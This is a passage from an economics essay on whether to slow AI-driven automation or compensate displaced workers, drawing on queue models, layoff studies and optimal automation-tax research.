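Opponents also fear that temporary protection would become permanent, because the people it protects will lobby to keep it. Customers would each pay a little more and newcomers would lose the chance to offer the service in a different way, but neither group has as much reason to organize.

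Some economists who want government to shape AI share the worry about protected professions. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) favor technology that makes human expertise more valuable. But their proposals, as summarized by the Hamilton Project, which published the paper, include looser licensing, because licensing rules may protect incumbents from new competitors. By contrast, Brookings' *A people-first vision for the future of work* suggests minimum staffing laws for schools and other care work. Such laws already exist for air traffic control and nuclear power plants, and few people would want to repeal them. Staffing laws can make a service safer or better while also protecting the people who provide it, so it is hard to tell when one is no longer needed.

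Supporters of pacing have good answers to part of this. A tax on automation, or a limit on how quickly any employer may lay people off, would not require officials to predict which occupations will shrink. Compensation can run into the same problem if it is reserved for people displaced by AI, because someone has to decide who they are, but general unemployment insurance avoids this.

The objection about capture is harder to answer, because a later legislature can extend an end date written into the law. It is strongest against rules that protect a named occupation and weaker against a tax on all automation, which gives no single profession as much to defend. Firms would still lobby for exemptions from the tax.

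### Automation will come anyway

The last argument is that slowing AI is futile. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make this case in *The future of AI is already written*, on behalf of Mechanize, a startup that wants to automate the entire economy. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, where barriers can delay the water but not keep it from reaching the bottom.

Barnett and colleagues infer that nobody really chooses the order in which technologies appear, partly because inventions tend to arrive once the necessary knowledge exists, whoever is working on them. In 1886, for example, Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently found the same way to smelt aluminum on opposite sides of the Atlantic.

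Barnett and colleagues then consider cases in which societies tried to refuse a technology. Countries could restrict nuclear power because coal and gas did much the same job, but many still built nuclear weapons, which had no substitute. In the 1990s, the United States tried to restrict strong encryption, but gave up within five years as the software spread over the internet. They put AI in the same group as weapons and encryption, because a country that refused it would fall behind. They also expect machines that replace people to outcompete tools that assist them, since a person with a vacuum cleaner can clean only one room at a time, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody present.

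Mechanize has an obvious interest in this conclusion, and the essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. A bigger problem with using the argument against pacing is that its authors concede that delaying or regulating a technology may be possible, and pacing requires only delay. A restriction that collapsed after five years would fail to stop a technology permanently, but five years is long enough to train a nurse and for many people near the end of their careers to reach retirement.

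The evidence from simultaneous invention is also about when people discover things, not how fast employers put them to use. Electric motors were available for decades before most factories made good use of them. Even nuclear weapons, the essay's best case, have spread slowly, and only nine countries have them some eighty years after the first test. Drago's *Technocalvinism* rejects the determinism more broadly and argues that people can choose to develop some technologies ahead of others.

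The remaining argument against delay is that full automation would be so good that people should want it sooner. Barnett and colleagues mention cures that could greatly extend billions of lives. If they are right about the benefits, even a short delay could do great harm, whether or not automation is inevitable.

### Where the two sides disagree on the facts

Some of this dispute is about values, such as how much work matters beyond the pay. But several of the disagreements are about facts:

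- **Will AI displace people faster than they can find other work?** The patient expect it to take decades. Many supporters of pacing think it could happen within a few years.
- **Would friction give way gradually or all at once?** Data from the next recession would help answer this.
- **How much of a displaced worker's loss can money and training repair?** Both sides accept that existing programs have gaps, but they disagree about whether better ones could do the job in time.
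- **Can governments find the jobs at risk early enough, or write rules that work without knowing?** Forecasts made now will be easy to check against employment in a few years.
- **Do temporary protections end on schedule?** The record of past import limits and licensing rules should say more about this than anything specific to AI.
- **How long could a slowdown last before competitors undermined it?** The answer may differ between a hospital, whose patients are mostly local, and a software company with rivals abroad.
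- **What would people lose from each year of delay?** Opponents count missed medical advances and cheaper services. The size of the loss depends on which uses of AI a slowdown would cover.

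## Does faster adoption harm workers more than slower adoption?

Faster adoption could harm workers more even if AI eventually takes over the same jobs. If this happens in five years rather than fifteen, retirements and resignations can cover less of the reduction in staff, so employers lay off more people. Those people also look for new work at the same time, which may make it harder for each of them to find it. The effect of speed is easy to confuse with the effect of the amount of automation, because a technology that spreads quickly has usually also replaced more work by any given date.

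### How many jobs can disappear without layoffs

Suppose 1,000,000 people work in an occupation and 4 percent of them leave each year to retire or do something else. In the first year, employers can cut 40,000 jobs without laying anyone off. If demand for the work falls by 3 percent a year, they need 30,000 fewer people, so they still hire 10,000 newcomers. If demand falls by 10 percent, they stop hiring and lay off 60,000 people. If it falls by 25 percent, they lay off 210,000.

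In the table, each decline continues until the occupation has halved, after which employment stays at 500,000.

| Yearly fall in demand | Time to halve | Total layoffs | Newcomers hired over 23 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 percent | 23 years | None | About 170,000 |
| 10 percent | 6.6 years | 300,000 | About 320,000 |
| 25 percent | 2.4 years | 420,000 | About 410,000 |

The occupation loses the same 500,000 jobs each time, but the number of layoffs depends heavily on speed.

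The ranking is reversed for young people. If the occupation had kept its size, employers would have hired about 910,000 newcomers over the 23 years. The slowest decline leaves the fewest openings because existing workers keep their jobs. After the fastest decline, hiring resumes within three years. The table makes the fast decline look better for young people than it would be, since experienced people who had been out of work would take many of the later openings. Even so, a slow decline shifts much of the harm from people who have the jobs to people who want them. The payroll data on young Americans suggest this is already happening.

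A beginner who cannot get into an occupation has usually invested less in it than someone twenty years into a career, and can train for something else. That is a reason to prefer that employers hire fewer people rather than lay people off, provided that other occupations are hiring. When few are, the damage can last. *Understanding the Scarring Effect of Recessions* attributes both the higher cost of losing a job in a recession and the persistently lower earnings of people who start work in one to employers in skilled occupations raising their hiring standards in bad times.

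The 4 percent rate is only an illustration. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1992) cites research showing that, in the county around Pittsburgh, about 13 percent of workers with at least four years at a firm left it each year between 1977 and 1987. About half of them retired and a third lost their jobs, which implies that roughly 2 percent of workers quit each year. An employer there could have shrunk by 8 or 9 percent a year through retirements and quits, without layoffs. The rate for a whole occupation is lower, because many people who quit do the same work elsewhere. People also quit less when other jobs are scarce, so employers can rely less on attrition when displacement is spreading quickly.

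### A queue for new work

Attrition determines how many people lose their jobs. Levy Yeyati, an economist at Universidad Torcuato Di Tella in Buenos Aires, models what happens to them afterward. He holds the final amount of automation fixed and varies only the speed.

Adoption follows an S-shaped curve. It starts slowly, is fastest at the halfway point, and slows again as fewer jobs remain to automate. If *a* is the share of the eventual automation that has already happened and κ is the speed of adoption, then

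da/dt = κ a(1 − a)

Multiplying this by the share of work that AI will eventually automate gives the flow of newly displaced workers. The flow peaks when *a* is one half, at

peak flow = (automated share × κ) / 4

Levy Yeyati assumes that AI will eventually automate 35 percent of work, and that a tenth of this is already automated at the start. If the adoption speed, κ, is 0.30, adoption takes 14.6 years to go from 10 to 90 percent of its final level, and displacement peaks at 0.35 × 0.30 / 4, or about 2.6 percent of the workforce a year. If κ is 1, adoption takes 4.4 years and displacement peaks at 8.75 percent a year. In a workforce of 160 million, those peaks are 4.2 million and 14 million people a year. In both cases, 31.5 percent of the workforce is eventually displaced.

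These people join a queue for retraining and new jobs. The number who return to work each year is

M = Z(1 − e^(−ρU/Z))

where U is the number waiting, Z is the most people the system can return to work in a year, and ρ is the rate at which each person would get through if there were no queue. Levy Yeyati takes ρ from records of federal training programs, which imply an average of about nine and a half months. In his main scenario he sets Z equal to the peak flow of the 14.6-year transition, 2.6 percent of the workforce a year. If 2 percent of the workforce is waiting, the average wait is then about 15 months. If 10 percent is waiting, it is nearly four years, because the system is already working close to its limit.

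A waiting worker occasionally gets a chance to leave the labor force, for instance by claiming disability benefits or retiring early. She takes it if it is worth more to her than staying in the queue. Staying is less attractive when the queue is longer, because her next paycheck is further away, and when a large wave of retrained workers temporarily lowers pay in the jobs that take them on.

Levy Yeyati uses two pieces of evidence to set how readily people leave the labor force in his model. In a January 2024 survey of displaced workers, about 8 percent had left by his measure. In a study of the long-term unemployed after the 2008 financial crisis, 9.3 percent left in a typical month, and ten extra weeks of unemployment benefits reduced that by about half a percentage point. He adjusts the model to reproduce the survey's 8 percent in the 14.6-year transition, so that figure is an input rather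 than a prediction.

### What the faster transition costs

When the transition takes 4.4 years instead of 14.6, the share of displaced workers who permanently leave the labor force rises from 8 to 26 percent, or from about 2.5 to 8.2 percent of the whole workforce.

The faster transition also brings productivity gains sooner, so Levy Yeyati calculates how large they would have to be to offset its costs. The faster transition increases market output on balance only if AI eventually raises labor productivity by at least 12.0 percent above its starting level. About 8.1 points of that compensate for people who leave work, and 3.8 for the time that everyone spends in the queue. The break-even gain falls to 7.2 percent if the calculation also includes the value of free time to those who leave, which he puts at 58 percent of the earnings they give up. Of the three outside estimates of AI's productivity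 gain that he considers, the highest, 9.4 percent, exceeds the 7.2 percent threshold but not the 12.0 percent one, and the other two fall below both.

The queue also gives firms a reason to automate too soon, because they don't bear the harm that each layoff does to other workers in the queue. Suppose the system can return only 30 people a year to work, however many are waiting. Any chance a new person has of getting through then reduces the others' chances. Economists call this a congestion externality, like the delay a driver causes the cars behind by joining a traffic jam.

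At the peak of the 14.6-year transition, one more displacement costs 2.51 years of average earnings. The displaced worker loses 1.22 years, and others in the queue lose 1.29 years, or about $95,000 at the model's average pay. If the displacement happens five years later, others lose only 0.46 years. Discounting for the delay would by itself reduce the 1.29 years to about 1.06, so most of the drop comes from easier conditions in the queue.

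A firm that automates when layoffs peak does not bear the costs to workers, so it will go ahead even if acting now earns it only slightly more than waiting five years. Waiting would cut the total cost to workers by about half. Making the firm compensate the people it lays off would not fully solve the problem, because it would still ignore the cost to other job seekers. A tax on layoffs when many people are already looking for work could, in principle, account for that cost. This externality is a stronger argument for slowing deployment than the lack of private insurance, because it would remain even if every displaced worker were insured.

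### Retraining capacity changes the answer

The cost of speed depends on how many people the system can return to work, and the relationship is not a simple one.

| Most people returned to work per year, as a share of the workforce | Gain needed to break even in welfare | Gain needed to break even in market output |
|---|---|---|
| 5.25 percent | 3.4 percent | 5.5 percent |
| 2.63 percent | 7.2 percent | 12.0 percent |
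| 1.31 percent | 9.0 percent | 15.5 percent |
| 0.66 percent | 8.1 percent | 14.5 percent |
| 0.44 percent | 7.6 percent | 13.6 percent |

Doubling capacity from the main scenario cuts the welfare threshold by more than half and reduces the cost each displaced worker imposes on others from 1.29 years of earnings to 0.31. Halving capacity raises the threshold, but cutting capacity further starts to lower it, because so many people give up even when adoption is slow. With capacity at 1.31 percent, 24 percent of displaced workers leave during the 14.6-year transition and 45 percent during the 4.4-year one. A country with very little capacity therefore gains less from the slower transition, although its workers suffer more in both.

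In an earlier version of the paper, from February 2026, Levy Yeyati concluded that governments should invest in retraining capacity "and then let adoption accelerate", and that the best speed of adoption was lower than the one firms would choose. The November version compares particular speeds and makes no claim about which is best. That change is sensible because the best speed depends on retraining capacity, which nobody has measured.

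### How far to trust the model

This capacity is hard to estimate, even roughly. The main federal program trained only 37,119 displaced workers in the year that Levy Yeyati cites, while his main scenario assumes the system can handle 4.2 million a year. But formal training is only one way back to work. Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, estimate that American employers were laying off about 9 million people a quarter in 2011, and note that many, perhaps most, job losses cause little hardship. An economy with that much turnover might absorb far more people than the model allows, though it might also struggle with a smaller number if they all need a new occupation.

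The model's welfare threshold depends more on how much work AI automates than on whether capacity grows. Capacity is fixed in the main scenario, and letting it grow by 5 percent a year lowers the threshold only from 7.2 to 6.5 percent. The threshold is 3.8 percent if AI eventually automates 25 percent of work and 9.9 percent if it automates 45 percent. The model also doesn't shorten a worker's remaining career while she waits, which can overstate what people lose by giving up after a long wait.

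The model leaves out attrition, so it probably understates the harm from faster adoption. At the peak of the 14.6-year transition, employers eliminate the remaining automatable jobs at a rate of 15 percent a year. If 4 percent of the people in those jobs leave each year anyway, attrition could cover about a quarter of the cuts. In the 4.4-year transition, the peak rate is 50 percent a year, and attrition could cover only about 8 percent of the cuts.

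Even the slower transition would begin by displacing nearly 1 percent of the workforce a year, or about 1.5 million people in a workforce of 160 million. That is roughly ten times the number of job cuts that US employers attributed to AI in the first eleven months of 2026.

### What displaced workers lose in good times and bad

Research on layoffs can help test whether people suffer more when many others are looking for work. Jacobson and colleagues followed the quarterly earnings of Pennsylvania workers from 1974 to 1986, comparing people who left a firm after at least six years with similar people who stayed. Six years after a mass layoff, in which the firm shrank by more than 30 percent, displaced workers still earned 25 percent less than expected, with little sign of recovery after the third year. Workers who left firms that shrank less recovered within three to five years, although some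 had probably chosen to leave.

In the Pennsylvania data, displaced workers' losses also seem to depend partly on the local economy. Unemployment in 1982 and 1983 averaged 13.5 percent in Pittsburgh and 8.5 percent in Philadelphia, and workers displaced around Pittsburgh lost about $700 more per quarter in the long run. Jacobson and colleagues estimate that if the whole state's economy had been as strong as Philadelphia's, losses would have been only 30 percent smaller. But 8.5 percent unemployment is still high, so this estimate probably understates how much a strong labor market reduces losses.

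Davis and von Wachter compared job losses across a wider range of economic conditions. They used Social Security records to follow men aged 50 or younger who had worked at their firm for at least three years and lost their jobs in mass layoffs between 1980 and 2005. They added up each group's lost earnings over 20 years, discounted at 5 percent a year. Men displaced when national unemployment was below 5 percent lost the equivalent of 1.06 years of their previous pay. The loss was about 1.6 years when unemployment was between 5 and 7 percent, 2.07 years between 7 and 8 percent, and 2.82 years at 8 percent or higher. The youngest men, aged 21 to 30, lost 1.7 years of pay if displaced in an expansion and 4.0 years if displaced in a recession.

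These figures fit the idea of a crowded queue, but they do not prove it. The 2.82 figure rests on about two years of data from the slump of the early 1980s. In a recession, employers also stop hiring because customers are spending less, whereas AI could make some services cheaper and leave people with more to spend on others. But demand eventually recovers after a recession, while an automated job may never come back. Automation could therefore be easier or harder on displaced workers than a recession with the same number of layoffs.

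Timing within the business cycle may matter as much as the average pace. Levy Yeyati cites research showing that routine jobs in the United States have disappeared mostly during recessions, which fits the Goldman Sachs finding on automation layoffs. If AI layoffs follow the same pattern, many workers will lose their jobs during recessions, when job loss does the most harm, even if adoption is slow over the decade.

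Slower adoption would not prevent much of the loss to each displaced worker. Even in the best conditions, the men in the Social Security data lost more than a year's pay. In Pennsylvania, people displaced from manufacturing who found work in the same narrow industry still earned 20 percent less than expected, and those who left manufacturing earned 38 percent less. *Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses* (Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury, 2018) found that most of the earnings losses among people who lost jobs in Washington State during the Great Recession came from lower hourly wages, which were slow to recover. With fewer people looking for work at once, displaced workers would find jobs sooner, but often not at their old pay. A slow transition helps workers most if they never lose their jobs.

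### Evidence closer to speed itself

A Swedish study, *Reconsidering the cost of job loss* (Cederlöf, 2024), comes nearer to comparing fast and slow job loss. Employers in Sweden usually lay off their newest staff first, so two colleagues hired at slightly different times can face very different risks of being laid off. Cederlöf used this rule to separate the effect of losing a job from the reasons an employer might pick one worker over another. People displaced in mass layoffs lost earnings permanently, while those displaced in smaller layoffs recovered fully. Large layoffs also prolonged unemployment and led some people to leave the labor force, as the queue model would predict. Cederlöf suggests that large layoffs may have these effects because they affect the local labor market. However, the size of a layoff is not random, and mass layoffs may be more common in places that are already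 in decline.

In *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline*, Edin, Evans and colleagues (2022) followed Swedish workers from 1985 to 2013 and compared those whose occupations later declined sharply with similar workers whose occupations did not. The average worker in a declining occupation lost 2 to 5 percent of earnings over the period, though the lowest-paid third lost 8 to 11 percent. By comparison, the average loss in the American study of mass layoffs was about 12 percent of 20 years' earnings. In a summary of the work, Edin and colleagues say that retirements, fewer new entrants and moves to other occupations probably reduced the losses, because the decline took years or even decades.

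The comparison with mass layoffs is imperfect because the Swedish average includes everyone who started out in a declining occupation, many of whom never lost a job, while the American figure covers only people who did. But the wider group is the right one for judging pace, since avoiding job loss is one of the main ways a slow decline is supposed to help workers. Sweden's retraining programs may also have helped, although Edin and colleagues report estimates for the United States that are similarly modest, though less precise.

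Earnings losses after a layoff also vary between countries. Bertheau, Acabbi and colleagues (2022), in *The unequal consequences of job loss across countries*, applied the same method to records from seven countries. Losses were three times as high in Italy, Spain and Portugal as in Denmark and Sweden, mainly because fewer laid-off workers found new jobs. The difference may reflect the countries' capacity to adjust, but they also differ in their industries, employment laws and general economic health.

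This evidence makes it likely that concentrated job loss hurts people more than the same loss spread out. It is a much weaker guide to how large the difference would be for AI, and none of it confirms that the share of displaced workers who leave the workforce permanently would triple.

### When the next generation has to do the adjusting

Some transitions depend more on young people choosing different work than on retraining. *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions* (Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar, 2024) compared how the American labor market responded to new manufacturing methods after 1900 and to computers and communications after 1980. The paper used census data on men to test whether employment grew faster in the occupations that each technology favored.

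After 1900, workers under 30 and workers over 30 both moved toward manufacturing occupations, and the younger workers' response was only 21 percent larger. After 1980, older workers did not shift toward computer-intensive occupations, and almost all the growth in those occupations came from younger workers. Relative pay in those occupations rose in the 1980s, but relative employment did not start to grow until after 2000. Employers evidently wanted these workers long before enough people were able or willing to do the jobs.

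Adão and colleagues attribute the difference to how specific the skills were. They measured the mix of manual, routine and cognitive tasks in each occupation and found that the growing manufacturing jobs were much more similar to work in the rest of the economy than the growing computer jobs were. When new jobs demand unfamiliar skills, experienced workers struggle to move into them, and the workforce changes mainly as older people retire and younger ones replace them.

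How much time workers need to adjust to AI depends on how closely the new jobs resemble the old ones. A few extra years and some training may be enough for displaced office workers who can move to similar jobs. But if most of the growth is in nursing or electrical work, many older workers will never switch, and adjustment will take closer to a working life. With forty-year careers, about 37 percent of workers would reach retirement during a 14.6-year transition and 11 percent during a 4.4-year one. Delaying adoption by two or three years would do little for most of the workers who don't retire during the transition unless they could also retrain.

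This research does not support slowing technology in general. In Adão and colleagues' model, slow adjustment by workers reduces the benefits of an innovation, because the gains take longer to arrive and go mostly to later generations. Adjustment through generational turnover also requires growing occupations to hire beginners, so a slow rollout that protected experienced staff by closing off entry-level jobs could hold back the people it depends on.

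### What would settle the matter

The most useful missing evidence is how much longer people take to find work when more people from similar jobs are also looking. Researchers could use state unemployment insurance records to compare similar workers who lost jobs in the same region in different years, and see whether those displaced alongside many others took longer to return to work. In Levy Yeyati's main scenario, the average wait for work roughly triples when the share of the workforce in the queue rises from 2 to 10 percent. Even a much smaller surge in job seekers in one city or occupation would show whether waits start to lengthen as he assumes.

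Large layoffs tend to happen where work is already scarce, which makes their effects hard to isolate. In *Identifying Vulnerable Displaced Workers*, Bana (2019) found that people displaced from an occupation that was shrinking in their state earned less afterward and were out of work longer. Displaced workers may have been competing with one another for jobs, or employers may no longer have wanted their skills. A better test would use layoffs whose timing had little to do with local conditions, such as those caused by a merger that closes offices in both strong and weak job markets. Large employers could help by introducing the same AI system on different dates at comparable sites and reporting what happened to staff and to applicants they would otherwise have hired.

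Researchers also need to learn how quickly colleges and employers can expand the number of people they take on. A short delay could prevent much of the damage if they can double that number within a year or two, but would mostly postpone the damage if expansion takes a decade. If people keep finding work just as quickly while displacement rises, the congestion argument fails. Attrition would then be the main remaining reason to think that speed itself harms workers, and it would be a stronger reason to limit how fast employers lay people off than to limit how fast they adopt AI.

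## Is it better to slow the technology or to compensate the workers?

The usual argument for compensating workers instead of slowing automation assumes that the government can tell who has lost out. Several recent models cover the case where it can't. Most support a small, temporary tax on automation alongside the usual taxes and benefits, with much less support for bans and delays.

### The case for paying

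Suppose a clerk earns $50,000 a year and a machine can do the same work for $40,000. If the firm buys the machine, it saves $10,000. The clerk finds another job at $45,000 and is $5,000 worse off. The government could take $7,000 of the saving and give it to the clerk, and both the firm and the clerk would be better off than before. Keeping the machine out would protect the clerk, but the firm would give up a saving that is $5,000 larger than the clerk's loss.

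This depends on the clerk finding the other job. If there is no other job, the clerk loses $50,000 a year, and a $10,000 saving can't make up for it.

Governments have to raise money through taxes that discourage work or spending. In 1971, the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees showed that a government should still leave firms free to produce as cheaply as they can, if it can tax every good and every kind of labor at its own rate. Economists call this production efficiency. It implies that such a government should not tax robots, because firms use them to make other things.

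*Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (Costinot and Werning, 2022) points out that real governments have fewer tools. They tax people by income and not by occupation, so a clerk and an engineer who earn the same amount pay the same tax. A tax on machines can then raise clerks' pay relative to engineers' pay before either group is taxed, which an income tax can't do. A summary of related research on the economics site VoxEU gives the same two reasons why the 1971 result fails for robots: governments can't tax each kind of worker separately, and automation changes what each kind earns.

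### Taxing machines while people are stuck

How much a tax on machines helps depends on how long people stay in the jobs that machines are taking. Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, picture the economy as a set of islands, each standing for a group of jobs. A new technology arrives on some of the islands and can do the work there. A machine that replaces one worker costs 1/A, where A is the technology's productivity, and the cost falls as A rises. Firms won't pay a worker more than the machine costs them, so with a tax of τ on machines, the wage on a disrupted island is

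wage = (1 + τ) / A

Meanwhile, wages on the other islands rise. Workers can move there, but only slowly.

Lehr and Restrepo infer how quickly workers leave declining jobs from what happened to people in routine jobs, such as clerks and production workers. By 2007, people who had held these jobs in 1985 had fallen 16 percent behind similar workers. That gap was about 70 percent as large as the fall in what the jobs themselves paid. If moving had been easy, most people would have escaped the decline. To match these figures, workers in the model have to leave routine jobs at a rate of only 2.7 percent a year. At that rate, about three-quarters of the original workers would still be in routine jobs after ten years if nobody retired. For industries hit by Chinese imports, the rate is 1.8 percent.

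The best tax on a technology satisfies

τ = Σ (ℓw / m) × (χ / χ̄ − 1) × (−∂ln w / ∂ln k)

The sum runs over all the islands. On each one, ℓw is the workers' total pay, and χ/χ̄ is how much an extra dollar is worth to them compared with what it is worth to the average person. The last term is the percentage by which their pay falls when firms use 1 percent more of the technology, and m is what firms spend on it. The tax is worth most early on, when many people are still on the disrupted islands and firms spend little on machines. It falls to zero in the long run, because by then everyone has left those islands.

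Lehr and Restrepo calculate that the best tax on the automation of routine jobs would have been 7.5 to 10 percent from 1985 to 1995. The government would then have phased it out, cutting it to 1 percent by 2020 in the fastest version. They calculate that the best tax on Chinese imports would have been 5 to 10 percent from 1991 to 2000, falling to 1 percent by 2005 in the fastest version.

Without a tax, automation reduced the lifetime welfare of workers on the disrupted islands by the equivalent of 1 to 3 percent of their consumption, while everyone else gained about 8 percent. The tax would have turned that loss into a small gain and reduced everyone else's gain by 1 or 2 percentage points. About 28 percent of workers started on the disrupted islands, so if every percentage point counts equally, the tax's total gains and losses are about equal. The case for the tax therefore depends on the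 view that money is worth more to people whose incomes have dropped.

In Lehr and Restrepo's model, higher benefits do little to replace a tax on automation. When the government can choose both policies, it raises the general tax rate that pays for benefits by only about one percentage point, and the tax on automation hardly changes. This is because income-based benefits go to anyone with a low income, including people who have chosen to work less, whereas a tax on machines raises pay only in the jobs that machines are taking. US taxes and benefits already make up for about 17 cents of each dollar of lost income, and once the model accounts for this, the best tax on automation is lower and ends sooner.

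The tax also gives people less reason to leave a shrinking occupation. If workers respond strongly to pay, the government should phase the tax out sooner. In some versions of the model, it should also promise to subsidize automation later, so that workers expect to do better by leaving.

### A tax raises money and a delay does not

A government could also protect wages by holding the technology back. In the wage formula, a 10 percent tax has the same effect as a 10 percent increase in the cost of making and running the machine. The hypothetical example below shows why the tax is still better. In it, 500,000 people remain in the occupation, and a machine that does one person's work costs $40,000 a year.

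| | No intervention | 10 percent tax | Machine costs 10 percent more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost of a machine to the firm | $40,000 | $44,000 | $44,000 |
| Yearly pay of a worker | $40,000 | $44,000 | $44,000 |
| Machines in use | 1.2 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| Tax revenue | None | $4 billion | None |
| Cost to the economy | None | $0.4 billion | $4.4 billion |

Firms face the same price in the last two columns, so they use the same number of machines. Under the tax, they pay $4 billion to the government, which can return it to the public. With the costlier machine, they spend the $4 billion on extra materials and labor, which are used up. In both cases, the economy also loses about $0.4 billion because firms do without 200,000 machines that would have saved up to $4,000 each.

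The workers gain $2 billion either way, at the expense of the people who buy what they produce. If a dollar is worth one and a half times as much to these workers as to everyone else, moving $2 billion to them creates an extra benefit worth $1 billion. That is more than the tax costs the economy, but much less than the costlier machine costs it.

Lehr and Restrepo test this in their full model by making the technology advance 50 percent more slowly. Even without a tax, welfare falls by 0.42 percent in the routine-jobs case and by 0.05 percent in the Chinese-imports case. If the government already has the best tax, faster progress always helps, because the government can raise the tax to protect wages and keep the revenue. In the working-paper version of their study, Costinot and Werning also conclude that technological progress is always welcome, even when a government's tax tools are limited.

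Delay works better when few machines are in use. If the occupation in the example still had 1.4 million workers and only 100,000 machines, making each machine $4,000 more expensive would waste about $0.4 billion but raise workers' pay by $5.6 billion. A tax would be better still, but the delay could be better than doing nothing. According to Lehr and Restrepo, faster progress is most likely to be good when workers change occupations quickly and the technology starts slowly. The case for delay would be stronger if a technology arrived suddenly in occupations that people struggle to leave. Some forecasts of AI are closer to that situation than the decline of routine work was.

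If workers can save, the best policy in their model even blocks automation completely for about five years, so that workers can put money aside and start to move before their pay falls. The block costs little because the machines are not yet much cheaper than workers. It has to begin early, and workers have to know that it will end. A five-year ban on an AI system that already did a job at a tenth of the cost would be far more expensive.

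Rules other than a tax can waste the money that a tax would collect. If a law makes firms spend $4,000 on paperwork for each machine, it protects pay as much as a $4,000 tax would, but the money goes to lawyers and consultants. A ban also raises no revenue, and it stops the most valuable uses, which would go ahead under a moderate tax, along with those that save almost nothing.

There may be other reasons to limit speed directly. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, show that a cap on how quickly a technology can scale up gives the best protection against the worst case when firms learn about the technology privately, by using it and as time passes. But their argument is about what regulators don't know, and it would apply even if no worker lost a job.

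### Colombia's sudden opening to trade

Lehr and Restrepo also apply their model to Colombia, whose government had to decide how quickly to remove protection against imports. It began cutting import barriers in 1990. Effective tariffs, which include surcharges and other barriers, had reached about 75 percent on manufactured goods. By 1992, they were about 25 percent in most industries. Imports rose from 10 percent of national income in 1989 to 15 percent in 1993.

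The model suggests that tariffs were cut too fast, because workers left the formerly protected industries at an estimated 3 percent a year. The best policy in the model was a large cut at the start followed by a slow decline, with tariffs still at a quarter of their original level in 2000. The actual speed would have made sense only if workers could leave at about 20 percent a year.

The workers disrupted by the fast reform, about 3.4 percent of the workforce, lost the equivalent of 10 to 12 percent of their lifetime consumption. A gradual reform would have reduced that loss by only 1 or 2 percentage points, and everyone else would have lost 0.1 or 0.2 points. Most of the harm came from losing the protection at all, so even with a gradual reform, making these workers whole would have required paying them.

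Colombia's government originally planned to reform gradually. It changed its mind partly because it feared that opponents would stop the reform halfway and doubted that a gradual reform would persuade firms to restructure. The model leaves out both problems. A temporary tax on AI would run a similar risk, since firms might delay changing how they work, hoping the tax would end early, and workers might stay in their jobs, hoping it would last.

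### Workers who cannot borrow

Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, argue for a similar tax without assuming that the government wants to reduce inequality. Their argument is about timing. Displaced workers can expect their income to fall and then partly recover as they settle into new work. They would like to borrow against that later income, but lenders are often unwilling to lend to people between jobs. Firms, meanwhile, compare present and future profits using the market interest rate, which reflects the choices of people with savings.

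An investment might reduce everyone's income by $1.00 now and raise it by $1.20 in five years. At an interest rate of 2 percent, the later $1.20 is worth about $1.09 today, so investors go ahead. But a displaced worker might be unable to borrow and be spending a fifth less now than she will in five years. With the preferences in Beraja and Zorzi's model, she would value the later $1.20 at only about 79 cents, so she would turn the investment down even if she received an equal share of the proceeds.

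Automation lowers displaced workers' incomes early, when they most need the money, while much of the gain in output comes later, once they have moved to other jobs. Firms ignore this and automate too quickly. In theory, a government could slow them down and make displaced workers better off without harming anyone. But a tax on automation alone would leave some people worse off. The government would also have to limit how many displaced workers moved into other occupations, to keep up the pay of people already there.

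Beraja and Zorzi fit a more detailed model to the decline of routine jobs since 1980. In that model, the best tax on automation starts at about 5 percent, rises to between 6.5 and 7 percent after a decade and falls close to zero by year 25. It lengthens the half-life of the transition from 16 years to 22. Taxing automation is therefore one way to slow it, and even a modest tax can slow it considerably.

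The benefit of slowing automation is small. Workers in the automated occupations gain the equivalent of 0.80 percent of their consumption, while other workers lose 0.19 percent and new generations lose 0.08 percent. Overall, welfare rises by 0.20 percent, or about $100 a year for someone who spends $50,000. In their 2022 draft, Beraja and Zorzi estimated a gain of about 4 percent, more than the government could achieve by giving each displaced worker $10,000. The published estimate is a twentieth of the earlier one and should replace it.

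The published paper makes a different comparison, between the tax and wage supplements. To help workers in the automated occupations as much as the tax does, the government would have to give them an average of $19,116 each, or about $1.1 trillion in total. That total is a weaker argument for the tax than it seems, because it covers everyone in those occupations, more than half the workforce. A program for only the workers who had suffered most would cost much less, but again the government would have to be able to identify them.

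### Other reasons to tax automation

Some workers are too far into their careers to change occupation. Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro (2017), in *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, assume that people choose between routine and non-routine work when they start out and can't switch later. In the 2020 revision, the best tax on robots is 5.1 percent in the decade from 2018, 2.2 percent in the next and 0.6 percent in the third. It then drops to zero, because the workers who chose before the policy began have retired.

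A robot tax makes it easier to give money to routine workers. Suppose a clerk earns $20 an hour, or $800 for a 40-hour week, and an engineer earns $80 an hour. If the government pays a benefit to people who earn $800 a week, the engineer can work ten hours and collect it too. The government has to limit the benefit to prevent this. If a robot tax brought hourly pay to $22 and $78, the engineer would have to work more than eleven hours to match the clerk's income. Engineers would then be less tempted to cut their hours, so the government could afford to give clerks a little more.

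One reason to end the robot tax is that supporting routine work encourages young people to choose it. But Rebelo and colleagues find that a government would always be tempted to break its promise to end the tax. Every decade, there is a new group of older workers who have already chosen their occupations, so taxing robots to help them no longer affects that choice. Temporary protection could therefore become permanent even under a government that cares only about the public's welfare and faces no lobbying.

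Costinot and Werning start from measured effects of robots on wages at different income levels, rather than modeling how robots and workers share tasks. In the published version of their paper, the best tax is between 1 and 3.7 percent of a robot's value, according to MIT Economics' *Should we tax robots?*. The range for a tax on imports is 0.03 to 0.11 percent. The measured effects on wages were similar, but the United States spends far more on Chinese imports than on robots, so an import tax distorts much more spending for the same help to workers.

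In a simple version of their model, Costinot and Werning show that the best tax on machines can fall as machines improve and spread, even while inequality rises. If AI came to account for a large part of the economy, a tax on it could become a less efficient way to help workers, and more of the help would have to come through income taxes. But the model has no transition, so it leaves out any benefit from giving workers time to adjust.

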